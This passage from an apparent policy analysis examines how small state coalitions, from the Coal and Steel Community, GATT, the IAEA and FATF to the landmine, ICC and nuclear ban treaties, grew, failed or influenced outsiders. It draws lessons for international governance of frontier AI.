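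Few of the benefits an AI coalition could offer meet all three conditions. Safety research and incident warnings are poor candidates, because an unsafe system abroad can also harm members, so they would usually do better to share what they know. A coalition could reserve shared computing power for its members, but a state that can rent it from American or Chinese companies has less need to join. Access to a large common market is more promising, for example if a company could have its model tested once and then sell it in every member country. Only the members can offer this access, although outsiders might retaliate against the members' exports. Advanced chips are probably the strongest candidate, because many states want them and very few can make them. But a coalition could withhold them only with the help of the countries that control their supply, above all the United States, and those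 countries would have to give up sales while China builds its own production.

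## How small coalitions grew into wide institutions

According to the second half of premise 4, coalitions that start small go on to gain wide membership. The Montreal Protocol grew from 24 countries to every member of the United Nations, but any state could join it from the start. Other coalitions admit newcomers only when their members agree, so the founders must decide whom to let in, when, and on what terms.

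### Whether to admit reluctant states early

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known case for starting small. They argued that an institution should begin with the states most willing to cooperate and admit others as they become more willing, because it would then end up with stricter rules than if it had begun with every state.

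Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that vote on a single pollution limit. State 1 wants a limit of 1, State 2 wants 2, and so on up to State 11. If all eleven decide by simple majority, they settle on 6, the middle state's preference. If only the five most willing states take part, they settle on 3, which is much stricter.

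If the other six states could join and change the stricter limit by simple majority, it would rise to 6. Downs and his co-authors assumed a two-thirds rule, which gives the founders' bargain some protection because changing the limit would take eight of the eleven votes. Eight states want a limit above 3, but one of them, State 4, would rather keep 3 than go above 5. If all eleven states had instead started together with no limit, which can be counted as a limit of 11, the same rule would have produced a limit between 5 and 8. The order in which states join therefore matters if later members find it hard to undo the founders' decisions.

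Gilligan objects that this trade-off between depth and breadth arises only when every state must accept the same limit. A reluctant state wants to go on polluting, but it gains nothing if its neighbours pollute more, so the willing states can give it a looser limit and keep strict limits for themselves.

In his numerical example, four willing states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a reluctant fifth would emit 2. One of the willing states proposes the terms, which lets it keep more of its own pollution.

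| | Proposer | Each of the other three willing states | Reluctant state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty among the four willing states | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Treaty among all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.2 |

Including the reluctant state makes three of the willing states cut more, because they get something valuable in return.

However, the reluctant state would be better off staying outside the treaty and benefiting from the other four's restraint. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that the treaty fails if any invited state refuses. In practice, the other four might go ahead without it, as they might under a minimum participation clause. His result shows that a wide agreement need not be shallow, but not that reluctant states will join one.

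Whether an agreement can safely ask less of reluctant states also depends on its purpose. The states Gilligan describes benefit from every unit of pollution that any of them gives up, which resembles the total-effort rule. A ban on building a dangerous AI system is closer to the weakest-link rule, so a looser limit for one reluctant state could defeat the ban's purpose. An AI agreement on incident reporting or research funding could vary its demands much more safely.

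Governments can also start with a wide membership and let each country choose its own commitment. Harstad contrasts the Kyoto Protocol, where countries negotiated targets together, with the Paris Agreement of 2015, where each country sets its own pledge. Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement, but the pledges are not legally binding and have so far been too weak to meet the agreement's temperature goals.

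### The Coal and Steel Community and the failed European army

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany place their coal and steel production under a common authority, in an organisation open to other European countries. France wanted to make another war with Germany impossible and to secure a say over German heavy industry. Britain stayed out because participants had to accept the principle of a supranational authority before the talks began. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the resulting treaty on 18 April 1951, and it entered into force in July 1952.

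The European Coal and Steel Community had more power than almost any international body before it. Its nine-member High Authority could tax coal and steel production and fine companies. In a crisis, it could also impose production quotas if the governments agreed. A court settled disputes. Any European state could apply to join, but the members had to agree unanimously to admit it and on the terms.

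The European Economic Community began with six countries in 1958 and admitted no others until 1973. Britain and six other countries responded in 1960 with a looser free-trade association, but Britain applied to join the Community the following year. France vetoed its entry in 1963 and again in 1967, and Britain joined in 1973 with Denmark and Ireland. The European Union, which grew out of the Community, reached 28 members in 2013 and has had 27 since Britain left in 2020.

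This history fits the advice to start with willing countries, since newcomers had to accept most of the existing rules. On 30 June 1970, the day membership talks opened, the founders agreed on equal access to one another's fishing waters. The four applicants had much richer waters. One of them, Norway, voted against membership in 1972, partly because of fishing.

The members also kept deepening their cooperation as their number grew, which a simple trade-off between depth and breadth would not predict. They did so partly by no longer requiring every member to do the same thing. For example, only eleven of the fifteen members adopted the euro when it launched in 1999. Gilligan suggests that the European Union's move from identical rules towards mutual recognition, under which members accept each other's standards, may have served the same purpose.

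The same six states tried and failed to build a common army. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States pressed for West Germany to rearm. The French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European force that would include German soldiers without recreating a German army. The six signed the treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952, but it could enter into force only if all of them ratified it.

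West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the European Defence Community treaty, while Italy waited for France. By then Stalin had died and the fighting in Korea had stopped, so the plan seemed less urgent. Many French deputies objected to giving up control of the army or to arming Germans at all, and Britain's absence would have left France alone to balance West Germany. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to end its debate without voting on the treaty. West Germany joined NATO the next year instead.

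A small group of friendly governments succeeded with coal and steel but soon afterwards failed on defence, even though the two plans had the same founders and much the same design. Some current proposals for AI resemble the coal and steel plan because they concern an industry. Rules on military AI would be closer to the defence plan, and one parliament could stop them if every founder had to ratify.

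### GATT and the International Trade Organization

After the Second World War, governments negotiated a modest trade agreement at the same time as a more ambitious International Trade Organization. Twenty-three countries concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in Geneva in October 1947. Its roughly 45,000 tariff concessions covered about a fifth of world trade, and several governments began to apply it provisionally on 1 January 1948. They expected the new organisation to take over the agreement soon.

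Fifty-three countries signed the charter of the International Trade Organization in Havana in March 1948. The charter covered employment, investment, commodity agreements and business cartels as well as tariffs. American business groups disliked its many exceptions, and in December 1950 the Truman administration gave up trying to get it through Congress. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States, so the organisation never opened. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) survived because the American president already had the authority to negotiate tariff cuts without a new vote in Congress. Its provisional form also let governments keep existing laws that conflicted with parts of the agreement.

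New members joined GATT on terms they negotiated individually. A country offered tariff cuts, and two-thirds of the existing members had to approve its entry. Former colonies could join more easily if the country that had ruled them sponsored them. A member that objected to a newcomer could refuse to apply the agreement to it without blocking its entry, as fourteen members did when Japan joined in 1955. By the end of 1994 GATT had 128 members, and the World Trade Organization replaced it the following year.

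GATT is a weaker example of a small start than its 23 founding members suggest. Gilligan points out that the founders made up about 60 per cent of the market economies of the time and a much larger share of world trade. They invited a wide range of countries and excluded none for being too protectionist. India, one of the most protectionist states, was an early member. The founders seem to have acted in line with Gilligan's theory, and their agreement let each country make different tariff cuts.

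Growth may still have made cooperation less deep. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* argues that even if an institution starts with no trade-off between depth and breadth, one can appear as more states join and decide by consensus. The trade data are consistent with this. Both GATT and the WTO were associated with the largest increases in trade when they had the fewest members, and the effect shrank as others joined until it was no longer statistically significant. But the later members were often poorer countries that had made few tariff cuts, so the average effect could have fallen even if the early members cooperated as much as before.

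The last round of GATT negotiations relied on pressure as well as bargaining. The United States and the European Community wanted every member to accept nearly the whole package, including new rules on services and patents. After joining the WTO, they withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that refused the package would have lost its treaty rights in the two largest markets. That threat made it possible to combine wide membership with far-reaching rules. Since then, the WTO's members have struggled to agree on new rules, and some have turned to smaller agreements among themselves.

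### How the International Atomic Energy Agency began

In June 1946 the United States offered the United Nations a plan for universal control of nuclear energy. The US delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and insisted on keeping the veto. A UN commission of twelve states approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

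In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would receive nuclear material from the countries that had it and make it available for peaceful uses. When the first talks with the Soviet Union made little progress, the United States drafted a statute with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal, which had either nuclear expertise or access to uranium. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the drafting group in 1956.

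A conference of 81 states then amended the draft and adopted it unanimously on 23 October 1956. The statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. This threshold ensured that some important nuclear states would take part but gave none of them a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being on 29 July 1957 and now has about 180 members.

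The drafting group was small for only two or three years, and the institution had wide membership from the beginning. This case therefore supports a narrower claim than premise 4, that a few states can prepare a text that many will accept. It also shows how a coalition can attract a rival. The eight original drafters started without the Soviet Union and brought it in before they finished, but the statute required far less of it than the Baruch Plan would have, and both it and the United States kept their bombs and built more.

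The IAEA's powers grew through later agreements. At first it could inspect only material and equipment that it had helped to supply or that states had placed under its supervision. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, and in 1997 the agency approved a model agreement that gave them wider access.

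States first accepted a wide but weak institution, then gave it stronger powers over four decades. They also accepted unequal duties, since states that already had nuclear weapons did not have to accept the same inspections as other states. Five countries had tested a bomb by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force. An AI agency that followed this path could have useful inspectors ready for a stricter agreement, but dangerous systems might exist before it had the power to use them.

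### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) spread its rules around the world without admitting most of the countries that follow them. The G7 created it in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, its 16 original members were high-income and represented most of the major financial centres. FATF had 39 members by 2019. Countries outside it belong to regional bodies that have promised to apply its standards, and FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions and observers in the whole network.

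FATF has no founding treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding. It sends experts to judge how well each country's laws and practice meet its standards. Countries with enough failing grades can be put on a public list, but they first get time to improve. FATF began listing countries in 2000, eleven years after it was founded, and introduced its present system in 2010. Most listed countries are on what outsiders call the grey list. FATF's *grey list* (2026) describes them as having committed to fix their weaknesses by agreed deadlines and accepted closer monitoring in the meantime.

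The political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks turn this mild announcement into a penalty. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she finds that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing greatly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing.

Morse explained the process in a later talk on her book. Regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers, and these fines totaled nearly $2 billion in 2021. Banks therefore need a simple way to identify risky customers, and FATF's list provides one. Customers in a listed country face delays and higher costs when they send or receive money, and some foreign banks stop dealing with the country. Local banks then press their own government to change the law. In the Philippines, grey-listing alone had little visible effect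 on lending from foreign banks, but lending fell sharply once FATF threatened a more serious listing.

By Morse's count, fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. The UN Security Council had ordered every state to criminalise terrorist financing in September 2001, but that binding order achieved little in eight years compared with what followed the new list. The order may still have helped the list work, since governments could hardly object to a duty they already had.

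Being allied with the United States did not keep countries off the list. The listed countries Morse discusses include Greece, Turkey and the Philippines, all US treaty allies. Their inclusion probably made the list more credible to banks, which would have less reason to trust a list that named only rivals.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question Morse's explanation and doubt that the list does much financial damage. Using a fuller record of listings, they find no statistically significant link between being listed and lower foreign bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks may not need to rely on a crude label for a whole country, because they can consult many other official lists and pay specialist companies for information about individual clients.

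Governments may have changed their laws because they expected to lose money if FATF listed them, whether or not listing would have had that effect. That expectation would still have spread FATF's rules, but another coalition could not count on governments expecting the same losses. Passing a law also does not mean that banks and police apply it well. There is fairly strong evidence that listing led governments to pass laws, but much weaker evidence that it reduced money laundering.

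An AI coalition could publish a similar list of countries with poor safety rules. Cloud providers, chip sellers and insurers could put market pressure on those countries, as banks do, but only if governments fined them for serving risky customers without proper checks. Most of the companies with that kind of influence over AI are American.

### What made growth possible

| Institution | Starting group | How others join | Later reach |
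|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community, later the European Union | 6 | All members must agree, and newcomers accept most existing rules | 28 members in 2013 |
| GATT | 23 | Two-thirds of members must agree, and newcomers negotiate their own tariff cuts | 128 members in 1994 |
| IAEA | 8 drafters, then 12 | Members approve new applicants | About 180 members |
| FATF | 16 | Members choose new members, while others join regional bodies | 39 members in 2019 and a network of over 200 |

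Only the European communities and GATT are clear cases of a founding group growing into a wide membership. The IAEA was open to countries worldwide from the start, and FATF still has a limited membership, although its rules affect many countries outside it.

In each case, the founders controlled something that outsiders wanted. European countries wanted to sell to the common market, and GATT's members could offer lower tariffs. States joined the IAEA partly to get help with nuclear power. FATF's members were home to banks that the rest of the world needed. Outsiders could not easily find an equal substitute, as Britain found with its free-trade association.

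The founders of each institution also included the states that mattered most for its first task. A coal and steel pool without West Germany would have been pointless, and so would a trade agreement without the United States. The IAEA came closest to adding a critical state later, but it attracted the Soviet Union during the drafting, by asking for little. A coalition of middle powers that hopes to win over the United States or China later would therefore be attempting something with no precedent among these institutions.

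China's entry into the WTO is a more hopeful precedent. In 1986, China applied to rejoin GATT, which its former government had left in 1950. It negotiated for fifteen years and accepted large changes to its economy before joining the WTO in 2001. China had not been essential to GATT at the start, but it was a major trading country by the time it joined the WTO. The existing members could wait because they held most of the world's market.

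The founders made different demands on newcomers. The European communities required common rules and grew slowly. GATT allowed different tariffs and grew faster. FATF demanded the same standards of everyone but did not offer most of them a vote. These cases suggest that Gilligan is right about agreements in which members can make different commitments, while the advice of Downs and his co-authors fits institutions with a single rulebook.

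Growth was slow even where it succeeded. The first new members joined the European Communities more than twenty years after the coal and steel treaty entered into force. It took until about a quarter of a century after FATF's founding for most countries to have strong laws against terrorist financing, though FATF took up that subject only in 2001. Founding a coalition quickly is therefore only part of the answer to premise 1. If an AI coalition depends on outsiders to achieve its purpose, its founders must also allow for the time it takes to bring them in.

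### The institutions that failed or stopped working

People remember these institutions because they lasted, so the examples give too favourable a picture of small beginnings. States founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within their first twenty years.

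Some of these endings were not failures, since nearly half of the 218 organisations merged with another or gave way to a successor. The Coal and Steel Community also counts as having ended, because its treaty expired in 2002 after fifty years, but the European Union took over its remaining work. The count also leaves out institutions that never opened, such as the European Defence Community and the International Trade Organization, so the failure rate of attempts to found an institution must be higher than the death rate of those that opened.

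Organisations with restricted membership were about three times as likely as open ones to disappear during the First World War or in the decade after it. Over the whole period, organisations with more members survived longer. This may be partly because successful organisations attract members, but a wide membership also helps an organisation find new work and funds when some members lose interest.

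Organisations that limited their membership but drew it from several continents are the group most like a plurilateral AI coalition, and they ended relatively often. Many were producers' clubs for a single commodity, such as the Association of Tin Producing Countries, which lasted from 1983 to 2001. Their survival may have depended more on commodity prices than on their size, so their record is only a reason for caution about AI coalitions.

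The subject of cooperation also affected whether organisations lasted. Technical and scientific organisations were among the least likely to end, and when they did, another body often continued their work. Security organisations were the most likely to end without a successor. On this record, an AI coalition that develops testing methods would have better prospects than one that tries to restrain its members' military programmes.

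Many organisations also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an active organisation as alive if its members traded with each other at least as much as their size, distance and other basic features would predict, and as a zombie if they traded less. About 52 per cent were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead.

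Trade is a rough measure of an organisation's health because wars, bad roads or other treaties can also affect it, and because it can miss useful work on other subjects. The Economic Community of West African States did little to free trade after it was founded in 1975, but it turned to security in 1990 and became an important peacekeeping organisation. In a later policy brief, Gray treats change as a separate state, alongside life, stagnation, and decline or death. Even allowing generously for such cases, her figures suggest that counting surviving organisations greatly overstates how many achieve what their founders wanted.

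Gray attributes much of the difference to staff. Organisations are more likely to stay active if they can attract able people and let them make decisions without constant interference from governments. The Caribbean Community put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to honour the Guyanese leader who helped found it. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the Americas, crime in the capital rose, and the organisation struggled to fill its senior posts. An AI institution would have trouble recruiting from the start, because few people can assess frontier models and AI companies can pay them much more than governments usually do.

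## Coalitions formed without the major powers

The founders of GATT, the IAEA and the other institutions that spread widely included the states that mattered most for each institution's first task. A middle-power coalition on AI would start without such states. Governments have tried this at least three times since 1997, with treaties to ban landmines, create a court for war crimes and ban nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China are not parties to any of them.

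A treaty without the major powers binds its members, and it may also change what outsiders do if it makes a practice shameful or costs them business. But it does not necessarily limit how much of a dangerous weapon or technology exists or who can get it, because outsiders' arsenals can grow even if every member complies.

### Fourteen months to a landmine ban

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes near, and they can kill farmers and children long after a war has ended. In the 1990s the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of charities, pressed governments to give them up entirely. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons negotiated for about three years and agreed by consensus on tighter limits in May 1996. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen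 and Herby, 1998).

Canada then invited the states that favoured a ban to Ottawa. Fifty took part in October 1996, and 24 others came as observers. In his closing speech the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria sent out a draft within weeks, and ten states, including Mexico, South Africa, Norway and the Philippines, formed a core group to organise the talks.

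In June 1997, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration that the treaty must ban the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The organisers let only states that supported the declaration vote at the final conference in Oslo that September, where a two-thirds majority would suffice if consensus failed. States that opposed the ban could attend as observers but could not block the text.

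The United States came to Oslo as a full participant and asked to keep using mines in Korea and to exempt some anti-tank systems that contain anti-personnel mines. It later dropped the Korean exception and asked instead for a nine-year delay to certain provisions. The other states refused, and the American delegation withdrew. Axworthy said they "were not prepared to pay any price" for American membership, as the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* records.

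On 3 and 4 December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's speech, 122 states signed the treaty. Negotiators had argued over how many ratifications it should need to enter into force. Some thought 40 was too many, while others worried about giving up mines before more of their neighbours did. They settled on 40, from any states. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes the Canadian parliamentary library as saying that this was faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

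Part of that speed came from leaving verification weak. Some governments wanted detailed inspections, as in other disarmament treaties, but others thought a clear prohibition mattered more and feared that inspections would deter states from joining. Members report every year on their own stocks and minefields. If one member doubts another's report, a majority can vote to send a fact-finding mission.

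### What the ban changed

The effect on members is clearest in their stockpiles. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, counts 94 members that have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. That is equivalent to about a fifth of the global stockpile estimated in the first survey, in 1999, which a rough count put at over 250 million mines in 108 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmine stockpiles and their destruction* (2019). Greece and Ukraine missed their destruction deadlines by many years. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

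States outside the mine ban treaty also seemed to change their behavior. The ICBL's *Treaty in Detail* credits the stigma against mines with bringing most of them into compliance in practice. Much of the evidence comes from people who worked on the campaign's annual survey. Casey-Maslen (2010), a lawyer and one of the survey's editors, wrote in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* that the major powers outside the treaty were respecting many of its provisions. According to the survey's 2019 edition, as reported in the Counter-IED Report's *Strong global mine ban norm marred by improvised mines trend*, Myanmar was the only state outside the treaty that used mines in 2018.

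But some countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty had stopped using or exporting anti-personnel mines before it existed. The United States last deployed them in 1991, in Iraq and Kuwait, apart from a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002, according to the Stimson Center. It suspended exports in 1992. The treaty cannot have caused either decision, though the wider campaign against mines may have helped sustain them.

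It is also unclear whether signing changes members' behaviour. Peace Science Digest summarises research by Kristian Gleditsch and colleagues, published in 2018, on governments and rebel groups that promised not to use mines. Governments that had not been using mines were more likely both to sign and to comply, so signing itself may have had no effect. The researchers found better evidence of an effect on rebels, who appeared less likely to use mines after signing a pledge.

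The destruction of stockpiles is stronger evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty changed what its members did. A state that has lost interest in mines can leave them in a warehouse, and states outside the treaty did roughly that. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that nearly all of these 33 states were still thought to have stocks. Members were probably more willing to give up their mines to begin with, but without a deadline many would have had little reason to pay to destroy them.

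### When the weapon became valuable again

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a tougher test for the Mine Ban Treaty because it persuaded several European armies that they needed mines. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Landmine Monitor also found extensive use by Myanmar between mid-2024 and October 2025, and reports of use by Iran and North Korea along their borders. It still lists twelve states outside the treaty as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines.

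In late 2024, the United States announced two shipments of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which the treaty would have forbidden if the United States had joined it. A year later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called landmines a "force multiplier" in a memorandum and removed geographic limits on their use (Department of War, 2025). He kept a rule that American mines must destroy or deactivate themselves, and he cited the 1996 protocol, the diluted agreement that Canada had found inadequate, as a legal obligation.

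Gilligan's reasoning complicates the case for going ahead without a major power. It suggests that the Oslo conference might have done better to give the United States looser terms and keep strict ones for everyone else. Delegates feared that exceptions would ruin the treaty, and they may have been right, since other states had asked for exceptions too. The United States could also have joined on those terms and left later.

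Five members of the Mine Ban Treaty, all bordering Russia, did leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland had done so by 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* suggests that the five states' main motive was to signal that they would do whatever it took to deter an attack. Ukraine announced that it had "suspended" the treaty, although the text does not allow suspension.

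The remaining members could do little about this. At their December 2025 meeting, they expressed regret at the withdrawals and rejected Ukraine's suspension. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that even this wording was too mild.

The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The five states that left are about 3 per cent of the membership, but their departure matters more than that share because the ban had become a burden for them, while most of the remaining members face no comparable threat.

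The mine ban treaty never controlled the ability to produce mines, which are cheap and simple enough for armed groups to make themselves. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar had 1,891 of these casualties and Syria 1,602, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Neither country had ever joined the treaty, and together they had just over half of the recorded casualties.

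### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression when national courts cannot or will not do so. At a conference in Rome on 17 July 1998, 120 states voted for its statute, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. The opponents included the United States, China and Israel. The statute required ratification by any 60 states and entered into force on 1 July 2002. Russia signed it but announced in 2016 that it would not ratify it.

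Unlike the landmine ban, the ICC has some direct power over outsiders. It can try a foreigner for a crime committed on a member's territory, even if the foreigner's government has rejected the court. Supporters say this does not break the rule that treaties cannot bind outside states, because any country may punish crimes on its own soil and the members have only passed that power to a court. The United States has never accepted this argument for its own citizens.

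The court depends on governments to make arrests. By the end of 2025 it had convicted fewer than a dozen people of the crimes it was set up to try, all of them African and none from a major power. Its first conviction, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, came only in 2012. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague. The country had left the court in 2019, but the charges concerned killings committed while it was still a member.

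Warrants against the leaders of outside states have had a smaller effect. The International Criminal Court issued one for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, and that August he stayed away from a summit in South Africa, which is a member of the court. A year later he visited Mongolia, also a member, which did not arrest him. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, has been wanted since November 2024 and visited Hungary the following April. A warrant makes travel less convenient for such leaders, but there is little sign that it has changed how they conduct their wars.

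The court may have more influence on its own members. The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that governments tended to kill fewer civilians after joining. But governments that join a treaty may already have been changing, so joining may not have caused the decline.

The United States has done far more to resist the International Criminal Court than it did to resist the landmine ban. A 2002 law authorises the president to use all necessary means to free Americans whom the court detains. The United States also persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to hand over Americans to the court, and suspended military aid to some members that refused. It imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor in 2020 and lifted them in 2021. It resumed sanctions in 2025 over the court's investigations of Israel and of American forces in Afghanistan, and by the end of that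 year had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors.

These sanctions freeze the named people's assets in the United States and prohibit Americans from providing services to them. Since banks and technology companies in other countries also depend on American business, the sanctions affect daily life in The Hague too. The court reportedly decided in 2025 to replace its Microsoft office software with a European alternative.

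The United States has not always opposed the court. It let the UN Security Council refer Darfur to the court in 2005, voted to refer Libya in 2011 and supported the court's investigation of Russian conduct in Ukraine. It seems to object mainly to the court's power over the United States and its allies. This fits the conclusion of the political scientist Adam Bower, whose book Birdsall reviews in *Norms Without the Great Powers*. Bower finds that states that reject the landmine treaty have still had to take its norm into account, whereas pressure to comply with the court's rules has been only partly effective.

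Members have also begun to leave the International Criminal Court. Burundi withdrew in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. Hungary gave formal notice in June 2025, two months after Netanyahu's visit. In September 2025, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they were leaving immediately, although the statute requires a year's notice. Most members have stayed, and the court had 125 in 2025. Several of the governments that left or announced departures had reason to fear that the court would investigate their own conduct.

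### The nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the hardest of these cases, because the states outside it believe their survival may depend on the weapons it bans. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks, as did nearly all the countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, after reaching the required 50 ratifications. More than 70 states have joined, none of them nuclear-armed.

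Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gave up very little by joining, because nearly all had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. South Africa, which had built its own bombs, and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet ones, had been rid of them since the 1990s. The prohibition treaty does add some duties, such as helping people harmed by nuclear tests, and it bars members from hosting another country's nuclear weapons.

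States outside the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have mostly tried to stop it from gaining any authority. In 2018 the five permanent members of the Security Council jointly rejected any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law, which can bind states that have not joined. In 2020, shortly before the fiftieth ratification, the United States urged governments that had joined to reconsider, which suggests it expected the treaty to do some political damage. A few investors, including the large Dutch pension fund ABP in 2018, have also dropped companies that make nuclear weapons.

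None of this has reduced any country's nuclear arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's grew from about 350 warheads in January 2021 to 600 in January 2025, and every nuclear-armed state is modernising its weapons. Supporters can fairly reply that stigma takes decades to have an effect. But the landmine ban had most of its apparent influence on states that hadn't joined in its first twenty years, when those states had little use for mines, and nuclear-armed states have shown no similar loss of interest in their weapons.

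| Treaty | Members | Outsiders | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Destroyed over 55 million mines, but five states left when threatened | Used and traded fewer mines, partly for earlier reasons, until the weapon became valuable again | Outsiders kept stocks and factories |
| International Criminal Court | Accept prosecution, though some ignore warrants | Some leaders avoid travel, while the United States sanctions officials | Not its purpose |
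| Nuclear weapons ban | Gave up little that they had not already renounced | Some loss of investors, with no change in military policy | Arsenals continue to grow or modernise |

### What could carry over to frontier AI

A coalition without the United States and China could still bind its own members. It could control how their armies and police use AI, and require tests before their public agencies buy it. Such rules would change a good deal if members already use AI in the ways the rules restrict. A promise not to train dangerous frontier models would be closer to the nuclear ban, since most members could not train such models anyway.

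Frontier AI as a whole would be difficult to stigmatize. Landmines had visible victims, and the rule against them can be stated in one sentence. Frontier models are useful to people in the member states, and much of the harm that worries governments has not happened yet. The companies that build these models also expect to earn a great deal from them, whereas no state outside the mine ban treaty had an economy that depended on landmines.

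A particular use of AI may be easier to stigmatise than AI in general. Autonomous weapons that target people are the obvious candidate. Løvold's suggestion that their opponents copy the landmine campaign is sensible as a way to recruit member states, but its effect on states that don't join is doubtful. Armies that rely on such weapons in a war will be at least as reluctant to give them up as Russia's neighbours were to go on without mines.

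Acting before armies depend on the weapon would help. Maslen and Herby cite blinding lasers, which states banned in advance, as a hopeful precedent. But states agreed on that ban by consensus in 1995, so it is better evidence for acting early than for acting without the major powers.

A coalition can influence AI companies through access to its members' markets, which the landmine ban could not do with mine producers. American and Chinese companies want to sell AI abroad, and a coalition can set conditions on what they sell to its members without the consent of the American or Chinese government, much as the ICC claims authority over crimes on its members' territory. A company might improve its models everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions, or it might sell a restricted version to the members and change nothing about how it trains or uses its models at home.

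The ICC's experience also suggests how the United States might respond if it disliked the conditions. Sanctions on a few officials disrupted the court's work because it relied on American companies for so many services. A coalition that regulated American AI while its member governments relied on American cloud services would be even more exposed. It would need alternatives in place before a dispute began, and these would take time and money to build.

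These three treaties set no precedent for controlling frontier AI capabilities. A coalition could restrict frontier AI abroad if it included the countries that supply essential chips and machines, but it would then differ from the coalitions behind these treaties because its members would control a critical part of the technology. If it did not include those countries, outsiders could continue to build more capable systems regardless of what its members agreed.

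Restraint may also be harder to sustain with AI than with mines. Poland can start making mines again fairly quickly because the technology is old. A country that stayed out of frontier AI for five years could not catch up so easily, and its government would know this when deciding whether to join or how soon to leave. The prospect of a growing gap could lead members to withdraw before any outsider threatened them.

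Strict exit rules might not prevent this. A member of the landmine treaty can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to keep the ban in force when it mattered most, but the clause gave countries that feared an invasion a reason to leave while they were still at peace. An AI treaty that blocked withdrawal during a crisis could similarly encourage nervous members to leave at the first sign of one.

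## Rules made by a few: legitimacy, rival blocs and universal bodies

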